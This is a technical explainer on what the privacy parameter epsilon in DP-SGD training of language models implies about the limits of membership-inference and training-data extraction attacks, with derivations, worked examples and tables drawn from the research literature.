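# What epsilon says about membership inference and training-data extraction in language models trained with DP-SGD

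## What differentially private training guarantees

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, over many steps until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. Some of that text may be private, and outsiders have recovered passages of it word for word from trained models. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the training procedure that limits how much any one piece of the data can affect the final parameters.

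The definition goes back to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, brought it to neural networks in the form that most later work uses. Let M be a randomized algorithm, here the whole training run, which takes a dataset and outputs a model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

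Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Suppose a company trains a small model on its staff's email, and one email gives the storeroom code, 4417. Let S be the set of all models that rank 4417 first after the words "the storeroom code is". Training without that email might still produce a model in S by chance, say once in 10,000 runs. The inequality then caps the probability of producing a model in S when the email is included. At epsilon = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so the cap is 7.4 in 10,000, plus delta. At epsilon = 8, the factor is about 2,981, and the cap is roughly 30%. The neighbour relation is symmetric, so the inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged. An outcome that is common without the email therefore cannot become arbitrarily rare with it.

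The probabilities here are taken only over the random choices made during training. Both datasets are fixed, and the definition assumes nothing about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows. The inequality limits only how much the probabilities can differ between the two datasets. If the model would have ranked 4417 first without this email, because forty other emails repeat the code, then ranking it first is consistent with the inequality.

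Delta is awkward to interpret because the same value can describe two kinds of failure. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) calls them catastrophic and graceful. In the catastrophic case, the algorithm has probability delta of producing an output that fully reveals a record. If each of n records runs that risk, the expected number of exposures is δn, so the usual advice is to keep delta far below 1/n. In the graceful case, the bound at the stated epsilon fails slightly, but a looser bound at a larger epsilon still holds. Gaussian noise fails gracefully, but readers can conclude this only if they know the algorithm uses Gaussian noise. As *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out, a single (ε, δ) pair with positive delta does not rule out the catastrophic case.

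### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent picks a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues change this procedure in two places to get DP-SGD. One step of DP-SGD runs as follows.

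1. Pick a batch at random, taking each of the N records independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately and clip it: if its length exceeds a bound C, scale it down to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
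4. Divide by L and move the parameters against the result.

DP-SGD clips gradients because they have no natural maximum length. Otherwise, an unusual email could change the sum of the gradients by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping limits one record's effect on the sum to at most C, and the noise is scaled to C.

Each training step leaks a little information, and an accounting procedure has to add up the leaks over the run. The simplest procedure sums the epsilons and deltas of the steps, but over thousands of steps the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. A record that enters a batch only with probability q is exposed less than one that is always included, and independent noise from many steps partly averages out. Abadi and colleagues used both facts to get a tighter bound, with a method they called the moments accountant. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵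 and 10,000 steps, it gave epsilon = 1.26, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. At 40,000 steps the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. The training was identical in each comparison and only the proof had improved, so an epsilon from an older paper may reflect the accounting method more than the model. Newer accountants have removed most of this looseness. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, treat current numerical accountants as exact up to rounding, because attackers who may choose the entire training set can nearly reach the computed limits.

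Up to constants, and within the range where the theorem of Abadi and colleagues applies, epsilon grows as

q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ,

where T is the number of steps. Quadrupling the steps should therefore double epsilon, and the move from 1.26 to 2.55 fits. The clipping bound C does not appear, since the noise scales with it. Neither do the number of parameters, the learning rate or anything about the text. A developer who wants a smaller epsilon can add noise, train for fewer steps, or lower the sampling fraction, which at a given batch size means finding more data.

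Step 1 assumes that each record is drawn independently (Poisson sampling), which *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) describes as the typical basis of the privacy analysis. Shuffling the data and cutting it into equal batches is faster, and Abadi and colleagues did this in practice while analysing independent sampling. When a run shuffles, the reported epsilon applies, strictly speaking, to a slightly different procedure.

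Abadi and colleagues allow for a strong attacker who knows the full training procedure, has the model's parameters, and may even control all of the training data except the record under attack.

### What counts as a record, and what counts as a neighbour

The meaning of epsilon depends on what counts as "one record". *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls this the privacy unit and contrasts two common choices. In example-level privacy, the unit is a single training example, which may not be enough when one person contributes many. In user-level privacy, it is everything one person contributed. Running text has no obvious unit. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) used sequences of 1,024 tokens, cut after documents were packed together, so one sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

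The other half of the definition is how neighbouring datasets may differ. Three relations are in use.

- **Add/remove:** one dataset has a record that the other lacks.
- **Replace-one:** both have the same size, and one record in the first gives way to an arbitrary different record in the second.
- **Zeroing-out:** a blank takes the place of one record and contributes a gradient of zero. This keeps the dataset's size fixed, which simplifies some proofs, and otherwise amounts to add/remove.

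The same training run gets a larger epsilon under replace-one, and the clipped sum shows why. Removing a record takes away a vector of length at most C. Replacing it can take away a vector of length C and put in one that points the opposite way, a shift of 2C under the same noise. The doubling also follows from the definition, with no reference to gradients. Write D₋ for the dataset without the disputed record, go from D to D₋ by a removal and from D₋ to D′ by an addition, and apply the inequality twice:

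Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₋) ∈ S] + δ
≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

So an add/remove guarantee of (2, 10⁻⁵) implies a replace-one guarantee of about (4, 8.4 × 10⁻⁵), with a larger delta as well as a larger epsilon. If delta is the same for both relations, epsilon can more than double, as Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Membership* for runs with large sampling fractions and little noise. An accountant built for replace-one gives a tighter figure than this general conversion.

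Ponomareva and colleagues describe the replace-one guarantee as about "twice as strong" as the add/remove guarantee at the same epsilon. A procedure that achieves epsilon = 2 under replace-one has met a harder condition than one that achieves it under add/remove.

The add/remove guarantee limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record was present. The replace-one guarantee also covers an attacker who knows that somebody's record was present and wants to learn which of two versions it was. Pradhan and colleagues measured the gap by fine-tuning the last layer of an image classifier thousands of times, half the time with a target record and half the time with a substitute designed to pull the gradient in the opposite direction. At large sampling fractions, the measured leakage exceeded the add/remove epsilon but stayed within the replace-one epsilon. When they trained networks from scratch,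 leakage still exceeded the add/remove epsilon if the attacker could set the gradients directly, but not if the attacker could only insert a crafted record. These results don't violate the add/remove guarantee, because it doesn't cover replacement attacks at that epsilon. But most software libraries compute the add/remove epsilon by default, so the figure they report can understate leakage to an attacker who is trying to distinguish two versions of a record.

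Papers define neighboring datasets differently, often with little notice to the reader. Abadi and colleagues use add/remove, and VaultGemma uses zeroing-out. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), add/remove is the natural choice for independent sampling, but the original trade-off analysis of DP-SGD, discussed below, used replacement.

### The trade-off curve

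Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define privacy through a test that is easier to picture than an inequality over every possible set S. An attacker receives the trained model and must decide whether Alice's record was in the training data. A false positive is answering yes when the record was absent, and a miss is answering no when it was present. Always answering no, for example, gives a false-positive rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%. The attacker's trade-off curve gives, for each α, the lowest miss rate that any decision rule can reach while keeping its false-positive rate at or below α. If the model revealed nothing, this curve would be the straight line 1 − α, which random guessing achieves. A training procedure is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, the attacker's curve lies on or above a chosen curve f.

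One family of curves matters most here. Imagine a single number drawn from one of two bell curves of unit variance, centred at 0 and at μ, and an observer who has to say which. The curve for that problem is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take μ = 1 and allow 5% false positives. The observer puts the threshold at 1.645, since only 5% of the first bell curve lies above it. But 74% of the second bell curve lies below it, so the observer misses 74% of the time. A procedure whose trade-off curve is never lower than G_μ satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%, which they call basically non-private.

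DP-SGD comes close to this family for a fairly simple reason. If every step used the whole dataset, one record would shift a Gaussian of standard deviation σC by at most C, so the two cases would be at most 1/σ standard deviations apart, and T steps would bring that to √T/σ. For random batches there is an approximation, which Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, use in their experiments:

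μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The formula gives μ ≈ 0.25 for the 10,000-step example above, but it relies on a limit theorem and can understate the leakage of a finite run. Gomez and colleagues therefore compute the exact curve numerically and report the smallest μ for which G_μ never rises above it. Their rule of thumb is that the fit is very good when σ is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ of about 0.61 is below that threshold, so its μ would need to be checked separately.

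### One pair is one point

A given training run satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs at once. Accept a larger delta and epsilon falls; ask for a smaller delta and epsilon rises. The function δ(ε) that lists them all is the privacy profile, and for a μ-Gaussian guarantee Dong and colleagues give it exactly:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1 the formula gives these values:

| epsilon | delta |
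|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

All four rows describe the same model. On the trade-off graph, each pair on its own gives only a crude bound made of straight segments,

f_{ε,δ}(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)},

and the full curve is what remains after taking the highest of these bounds at every α. Publishing one pair keeps two sloping lines that touch the curve and throws the rest away.

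Reporting only epsilon and delta can make a model look much more vulnerable to membership inference than it is. For an image classifier trained to epsilon = 8 at delta = 10⁻⁵, Gomez and colleagues calculated the largest share of true members an attacker could detect at a 10% false-positive rate. The limit is 61% based on the full privacy curve, but 99.95% based on the published pair alone, because some algorithm with the same pair could leak that much.

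Comparing epsilons across papers is risky because each epsilon depends on the delta reported with it. A Gaussian mechanism with epsilon = 8 at delta = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26 and is more private than one with epsilon = 6 at delta = 10⁻⁵, which has μ = 1.31. There is no agreed standard for how small delta must be, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* notes that whoever reports the guarantee can pick a delta that makes epsilon look better. The same paper has reservations about replacing epsilon with μ, since μ is on a different scale from the epsilons people are used to and can be a loose summary when the noise is not Gaussian. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) suggests μ ≈ ε/5 as a conservative general rule for converting epsilon to μ.

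### Prompts do not use up the guarantee

Anything computed from the released model satisfies the same guarantee as the model itself, with the same epsilon, delta and trade-off curve. This property is called post-processing. It holds because the trade-off curve f bounds every test an attacker could run on the parameters to distinguish "Alice in" from "Alice out", including tests that first compute something else from the parameters.

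Under this property, an attacker can send a million prompts to a language model, choose each based on earlier answers, read the full next-token distributions, or fine-tune the model on unrelated text without raising the limit on the attack's success. More prompts may well bring a weak attacker closer to that limit. Privacy loss occurs when an algorithm uses the training data, and answering a prompt requires only the model's parameters. The property therefore does not apply to any other step that uses the training data. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that a developer who builds the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from the private text, or tries many training settings on it and keeps the best, has to adjust those steps or account for them separately.

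In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) object that differential privacy has come to be treated as protection against all attacks and audits of a released model, even though these have different goals. In membership inference, the attacker has a text and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. In secret recovery, the attacker knows the text around a secret, such as the words before a storeroom code, and tries to name the secret within a limited number of guesses. In discoverable extraction, a tester who has the training text gives the model its opening and checks whether the model produces the exact continuation, even if that continuation would have been easy to guess without the model.

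## From epsilon to membership-inference rates

Of these attacks, membership inference stands closest to the definition of differential privacy. An attacker who must decide whether Alice's email was in the training data is in effect choosing a set S of models. The answer is "member" if the released model belongs to S and "not a member" otherwise. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with the email produces a model in S, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training without it does. With these names the inequality from the definition reads

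TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The inequality also holds for the models outside S, and with the two datasets exchanged. Training without the email misses S with probability 1 − FPR, and training with it misses S with probability 1 − TPR, so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Solving for TPR gives the mirror bound:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

With epsilon = 2 and a negligible delta, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can detect at most 7.4% of members. At 20% false positives, the direct bound is 148%, too high to limit the attacker, but the mirror bound is 89%. The two bounds are the sloping segments of the curve f_{ε,δ} from the previous section turned upside down, since TPR is one minus the miss rate.

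Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved the converse in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. If both bounds hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The bounds on the attacker's error rates are therefore equivalent to the definition of differential privacy.

### Advantage, accuracy and AUC

Researchers often compress an attack into one number. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, introduced the advantage, TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, derived its ceiling in a few lines. Write both bounds in terms of the attacker's two errors:

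FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ
(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε) · (1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ), and therefore

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when the record is present half the time. It equals (1 + advantage)/2, so it is at most (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). An attacker reaches this maximum only where the two bounds meet, with false-positive and miss rates both equal to (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, the maximum is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

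Most attacks compute a score, such as how well the model predicts the disputed text, and answer "member" when the score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold traces out the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR, and the area under this curve (AUC) measures the attack across all thresholds. Under pure differential privacy the highest possible ROC curve consists of two straight lines. One runs from (0, 0) up to the corner (c, 1 − c), where c = 1/(1 + e^ε), and the other runs from the corner to (1, 1). The area under them is

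c(1 − c)/2 + (1 − c)(2 − c)/2 = 1 − c = e^ε/(1 + e^ε),

so the largest possible AUC is the same number as the largest possible balanced accuracy. With a positive delta the AUC ceiling becomes 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε), which is higher than the accuracy ceiling by less than delta.

With delta set to zero, the ceilings are:

| epsilon | balanced accuracy and AUC | advantage | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
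| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.74% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

The last column changes little over the first three rows and then rises sharply. Up to epsilon = 2, an FPR of 0.1% is far to the left of the corner, and the direct bound applies. At epsilon = 8, the corner is at an FPR of about 0.03%, so 0.1% is to the right of it. The direct bound would allow a TPR of 298% there, so the entry of 99.97% comes from the mirror bound.

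At epsilon = 8, the most accurate attacker the guarantee allows errs about once in 3,000 cases, which in practice is hard to distinguish from never erring. In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) calculated that if an attack is right in all of 2,000 trials, then at delta = 10⁻⁵ and 90% confidence the true epsilon is at least 5.6 to 6.25, depending on the statistical method. Even a perfect record of that length could therefore not refute a claim of epsilon = 8. The guarantee still limits attacks at extremely low false-positive rates. An attacker who tolerates one false alarm in a million can detect at most 0.3% of members, but this limit matters only against someone who screens an enormous list of candidates. Humphries and colleagues reach a similar judgment. They regard epsilon values from 0.01 to 0.1 as preventing membership inference,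 about 1 as intermediate, and 10 or more as giving no worst-case protection.

### How the ceiling came down

The bound on the advantage went through three versions. Yeom and colleagues proved the first, advantage ≤ e^ε − 1, for pure differential privacy. In effect, they showed that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) times the attacker's miss rate, then replaced the miss rate with its largest value, 1. This makes the bound much looser than necessary, because an attacker who misses every member has no advantage. Once epsilon passes 0.69, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, and no longer limits the attacker.

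*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the direct bound with delta included. Under this bound, FPR is at least e^(−ε) · (TPR − δ), so the advantage is at most (1 − e^(−ε)) · TPR + δe^(−ε). The paper then sets TPR to 1, which gives a ceiling of 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε). This ceiling never exceeds 1, but it is loose, because under pure differential privacy an attacker who catches every member must also flag every non-member. That constraint follows from the mirror bound, and Humphries and colleagues obtained a tighter ceiling by using both bounds. For delta = 0, the three ceilings on the advantage compare as follows.

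| epsilon | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 6.389 | 0.865 | 0.762 |

For small epsilon, the two older upper bounds are both close to epsilon, and the newest is close to half of epsilon. In 2020, Jayaraman and colleagues bounded the advantage separately at each false-positive rate α, as 1 − f_{ε,δ}(α) − α. Maximizing this expression over α gives the formula of Humphries and colleagues.

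One can also run the bounds backwards, from an attack's error rates to a lower limit on epsilon. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues solve both for epsilon and take the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) and ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an attack detects 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The second expression gives ln 20, so epsilon must be at least 3.0. If someone reports only the attack's advantage, 0.19, the formula from Humphries and colleagues gives only epsilon ≥ 0.38. An attack with 59% true positives and 40% false positives has the same advantage but is possible at a much smaller epsilon. The rates at low FPR are therefore better evidence about epsilon than a single summary such as advantage.

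All these ceilings require an epsilon defined for the same change to the training set that the experiment makes. Yeom et al. and Humphries et al. keep the size of the training set fixed, so another record replaces the disputed one when it is absent, and their proofs use the replace-one relation. An add/remove epsilon of 2 guarantees only a replace-one epsilon of about 4, which raises the accuracy ceiling in this experiment from 0.88 to 0.98.

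### What the attacker may believe afterwards

Balanced accuracy and advantage are calculated as if the record were equally likely to be in or out of the training set. This is far from true in an example from Jayaraman and colleagues, where a hospital trains a model on the patients it admitted during an epidemic and the attacker's candidates are everyone in the city. Hardly any of the candidates are members. A candidate cares about how sure the attacker can be when the attack labels them a member.

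Let p be the probability of membership that the attacker assumes before seeing the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a "yes" are the earlier odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. Under pure differential privacy this ratio is at most e^ε, so

posterior odds ≤ e^ε · p/(1 − p).

With a prior of 1% and epsilon = 2, the prior odds of membership are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 7.39 gives odds of at most 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of 6.9%. An attack that may reach 88% accuracy when half the candidates are members therefore still leaves the attacker more than 93% sure that a flagged person is not a member. The guarantee also limits how firmly an attacker can rule somebody out, because no evidence from the model can push the probability below 0.14%.

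At epsilon = 8, the same 1% prior can rise to 97%, but a prior of one in a million can rise only to 0.3%.

Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, proved this bound for any prior when each record in a larger pool enters the training set independently with its own probability. Their proof pairs every training set that contains the disputed record with the same set minus that record. Within each pair, the guarantee limits the ratio of output probabilities to e^ε. Because the record was drawn independently, the odds of one set against the other are the same in every pair, so the limit still holds after summing over all training sets. In the example above, the new bound gives 6.9%, while an earlier bound by Sablayrolles and colleagues, p + ε/4, gives 51%.

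The dependence on p suggests a defence that does not change epsilon. A developer who has far more data than the model needs can include each record in the training set with probability 1% and keep the selection secret. Even an attacker who knows the whole pool then starts from a prior of 1%. This makes the training set much smaller, and Thudi and colleagues leave that trade-off to the developer.

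### Why delta spoils the bound on certainty

The posterior-odds bound can fail whenever delta is above zero. In the catastrophic case, the released model reveals the record with probability delta, and the attacker is then certain of membership whatever epsilon is. The ceilings on advantage and accuracy barely change, because they average over all outcomes and an event of probability delta adds at most delta to the advantage. The posterior odds, by contrast, are conditional on the attacker answering "yes", which the attacker can choose to do only in these rare cases.

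The bound also fails for DP-SGD with ordinary Gaussian noise, as Thudi and colleagues show with a one-weight model. One record, whose gradient is practically zero, is always in the training data. A second record is included with probability 1/2 and, if included, lowers the weight by exactly 1 after clipping. Training is a single step with epsilon = 1, delta = 10⁻⁵ and noise of standard deviation 4.04. The attacker answers that the second record is a "member" only if the final weight is below some threshold. With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, the probability that a "member" answer is correct could not exceed 73%, but here it approaches 100% as the threshold is lowered.

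Given the two bell curves in this example, certainty passes 73% only when the threshold is about 3.9 standard deviations below the starting weight. Training with the second record produces a weight that low in only about one in 9,000 runs.

A usable bound therefore has to include how often the attack says "yes". In terms of the true-positive rate, the version that Thudi and colleagues proved is

certainty after "yes" ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · ((1 − p)/p) · (1 − δ/TPR)),

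for attacks whose TPR is greater than delta. Take epsilon = 2, delta = 10⁻⁵ and a prior of 1% again. If the attack detects 1% of members, the ceiling is 6.95%, practically the old value. If it detects only 0.002% of them, the ceiling rises to 13%, and at 0.001% or less there is no ceiling. For attacks that find a noticeable share of the members, the simple odds calculation remains safe at any reasonable delta.

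Jayaraman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by fixing the false-positive rate in advance. They then put the largest TPR that f_{ε,δ} allows at that rate into Bayes' rule. For epsilon = 5, delta = 10⁻⁵, 1% false positives and 100 non-members for every member, the advantage can be as high as 0.98, which is nearly perfect. Yet only about half of the people the attacker flags are members, so a flagged person could still plausibly deny having been in the data.

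### What a single pair hides

Every ceiling so far uses one (ε, δ) pair and assumes the worst algorithm compatible with it. DP-SGD is usually much more private than that algorithm. *VaultGemma* has a guarantee of ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for which the formulas above give an accuracy ceiling of 0.881. If its trade-off curve is Gaussian, we can find μ by setting δ(2) = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the formula that Dong and colleagues proved for Gaussian guarantees. Solving numerically gives μ ≈ 0.331. The best test between two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ puts its threshold halfway between the means and is correct with probability Φ(μ/2) ≈ 0.566.

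The accuracy ceiling therefore drops from 0.88 to about 0.57, not far above random guessing. The largest AUC, Φ(μ/√2), is about 0.59. It no longer equals the accuracy ceiling because a Gaussian ROC curve has no corner. The ceiling on the detection rate falls from 7.4% to 2.3% at 1% false positives, and from 74% to 17% at 10%.

The gap is this large because of where the pair touches the curve. For μ = 0.331, the direct bound from (2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) is exact at a false-positive rate of about 3 in 10 billion. At any higher rate it extends a straight line away from a curve that bends below it. The choice of a tiny delta, which is sensible protection against catastrophic failures, pushes the point of contact out to a rate at which no one would run an attack. Other pairs that describe the same Gaussian touch the curve elsewhere and give quite different ceilings:

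| epsilon | delta | accuracy ceiling from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.881 |
| 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.779 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.627 |
| 0 | 0.132 | 0.566 |

The bottom row gives the tightest bound on the advantage, even though its delta is far larger than the usual standard allows. With epsilon = 0, the definition becomes TPR − FPR ≤ δ, so delta is an upper bound on the advantage, and for a Gaussian guarantee this bound is exact.

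The figure of 0.57 is an approximation, not VaultGemma's guarantee. DP-SGD on random batches is not exactly Gaussian, and VaultGemma used too little noise for the rule of thumb from Gomez and colleagues to apply. A Gaussian curve fitted through one pair matches the true curve at that pair, but the true curve may lie above or below it at other false-positive rates. The published pair alone is enough to prove only 0.88. Proving something close to 0.57 would require the entire curve, computed numerically from the noise, the sampling fraction and the number of steps.

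Where the fit is good, the conversion also shows that some models with a large epsilon have more protection than epsilon alone suggests. For the image classifier that Gomez and colleagues examined at epsilon = 8, the 61% limit on detection corresponds to a μ of roughly 1.56 and an accuracy ceiling of about 0.78. That ceiling is well below the 0.9997 in the table for epsilon = 8, though it still isn't strong privacy.

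### When the ceilings are reached, and when they do not apply

The pair-based ceilings cannot be lowered without more information about the algorithm, because one algorithm attains them. Kairouz and colleagues describe it as a form of randomized response, a technique from surveys on sensitive questions. Its only output is a statement about whether Alice's record is present. With probability delta, it gives the true answer and marks it as certain. Otherwise, it gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one the rest of the time. An attacker who believes the statement is right with probability (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which equals the accuracy ceiling. At epsilon = 2 and a negligible delta, the statement is true 88% of the time.

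Kairouz and colleagues also proved that randomized response is the worst case. For any two neighbouring datasets, one can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm by further processing the output of randomized response, without looking at the data again. Since further processing cannot help an attacker, no algorithm with the same ε and δ leaks more. In a language model trained with DP-SGD, one record instead causes many small shifts under Gaussian noise, which is why the model's curve is smooth and its accuracy ceiling is much lower.

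Even the exact curve of DP-SGD is an upper bound on attack success that assumes an unusually powerful attacker. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) compares this attacker with the one in ordinary membership-inference experiments. Both have full access to the model, but only the attacker in differential privacy can also construct the training data, for example a training set that is either empty or contains the single value 10⁶. In ordinary experiments, the record being tested is a typical draw from the same source as the others. Thudi and colleagues similarly note that their own bound is exact only if the privacy guarantee is exact for all possible training sets at once. Attacks on real text usually meet neither condition and tend to perform well below the bound.

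An attack can also exceed the ceiling without violating the guarantee. The bounds hold for each fixed set of other records. Because they are linear, they also hold on average over many such sets, provided that the other records follow the same distribution whether or not the disputed record is present. Humphries and colleagues studied what happens when this condition fails. In their example, a developer trains a model on patients from one hospital, and the non-members come from other hospitals in the city. The model reflects features that the training patients share, such as local treatment habits. An attacker can then recognize a member because they resemble the group, even though the member's own record had almost no effect on the model.

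Differential privacy protects individual records but does not usefully limit what thousands of similar records reveal together. In the most extreme case, where all n records from a hospital are identical, the only general limit on the likelihood ratio is e^(nε), which is too large to be useful for any realistic n. When Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split real datasets into members and non-members, standard attacks could achieve perfect membership inference against models trained with differential privacy. Erlingsson and colleagues give a simpler hypothetical example in which every training image begins with a black pixel and every test image with a white one, so an attacker can sort them perfectly without using the model. Measured accuracy above the ceiling is therefore evidence of a broken guarantee only if members and non-members come from the same distribution.

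## From epsilon to the chance of recovering a secret

Extracting the storeroom code from a model is usually more alarming than learning that an email was in its training data. The upper bounds on membership inference are a poor guide to the risk of extraction. At epsilon = 8, they allow for an attacker who is almost never wrong about membership, yet models trained with far larger epsilons have not revealed random digits from their training data.

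Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, found this with a small network of about 600,000 parameters that predicts text one character at a time. They trained it on the Penn Treebank, 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they added one sentence, "the random number is", followed by nine random digits. They called this planted sentence a canary. Nothing else in the data helps to predict random digits, so a model that assigns these digits a higher probability than others must have learned them from the canary.

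To measure that preference, sort all N = 10⁹ possible numbers from the one the model finds likeliest to the one it finds least likely. If the true number comes at rank r, its exposure is

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

A canary in first place has the largest possible exposure, log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. Each extra point halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try. Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure by scoring a sample and fitting a smooth curve to the scores. This estimate can be slightly above the true maximum.

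Exposure can reveal a leak long before the model prints the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore uses the same formula on fine-tuned language models to catch small increases in a code's likelihood when the generated responses show no memorization.

Carlini and colleagues trained the network with and without DP-SGD's clipping and noise, keeping delta at 10⁻⁹. Test loss measures prediction error on new text, so lower is better.

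| epsilon | test loss | estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| no differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

They could extract the digits only from the model in the top row. Common techniques against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not prevent extraction, but DP-SGD did at every epsilon they tried. At an exposure of 3.2, about 109 million candidates rank ahead of the true number. Digits the model had never seen would by chance score that high 11% of the time.

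An epsilon of 89, let alone a billion, puts no meaningful limit on membership inference. The exposures are low partly because nine random digits are hard to guess, and a differential privacy guarantee preserves much of that difficulty. One can calculate how much, and the calculation also shows which rows of the table the guarantee cannot explain.

### A guessing game against the model

Che and colleagues define the game in a form that suits language models. A training record consists of a public opening, such as "the storeroom code is", and a secret drawn from a probability distribution called the prior. The prior reflects everything the attacker knows about the secret before seeing the model, including anything the rest of the training data reveals. The attacker gets the model, sends as many prompts as they like, reads the next-token probabilities, and submits a list of at most m guesses.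 They win if the secret is on the list.

Without the model, an attacker's best list of guesses is the m most likely values. The baseline, κ, is the chance that this list contains the secret. For a random four-digit code, κ is 1 in 10,000 with one guess and 3 in 10,000 with three guesses. If 30% of the staff choose 1234, and no other code is as popular, κ is 0.3 with one guess.

For a training procedure with trade-off curve f, every attack in this game obeys

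probability of winning ≤ 1 − f(κ).

The ceiling on the chance of recovery is 1 − f(α), with α set to the baseline. The same curve gives the highest true-positive rate a membership test can reach at false-positive rate α.

The proof turns the attack into a membership test. Suppose the code is 4417. To check whether the record "the storeroom code is 4417" was in the training data, the test runs the attack and answers "member" if 4417 is on the attack's list. The test's false-positive rate, α₄₄₁₇, is the probability that 4417 gets onto the list when the record is not in the training data. When the record is in the training data, that probability is therefore at most 1 − f(α₄₄₁₇). The same argument works for every other possible code z, with its own false-positive rate α_z.

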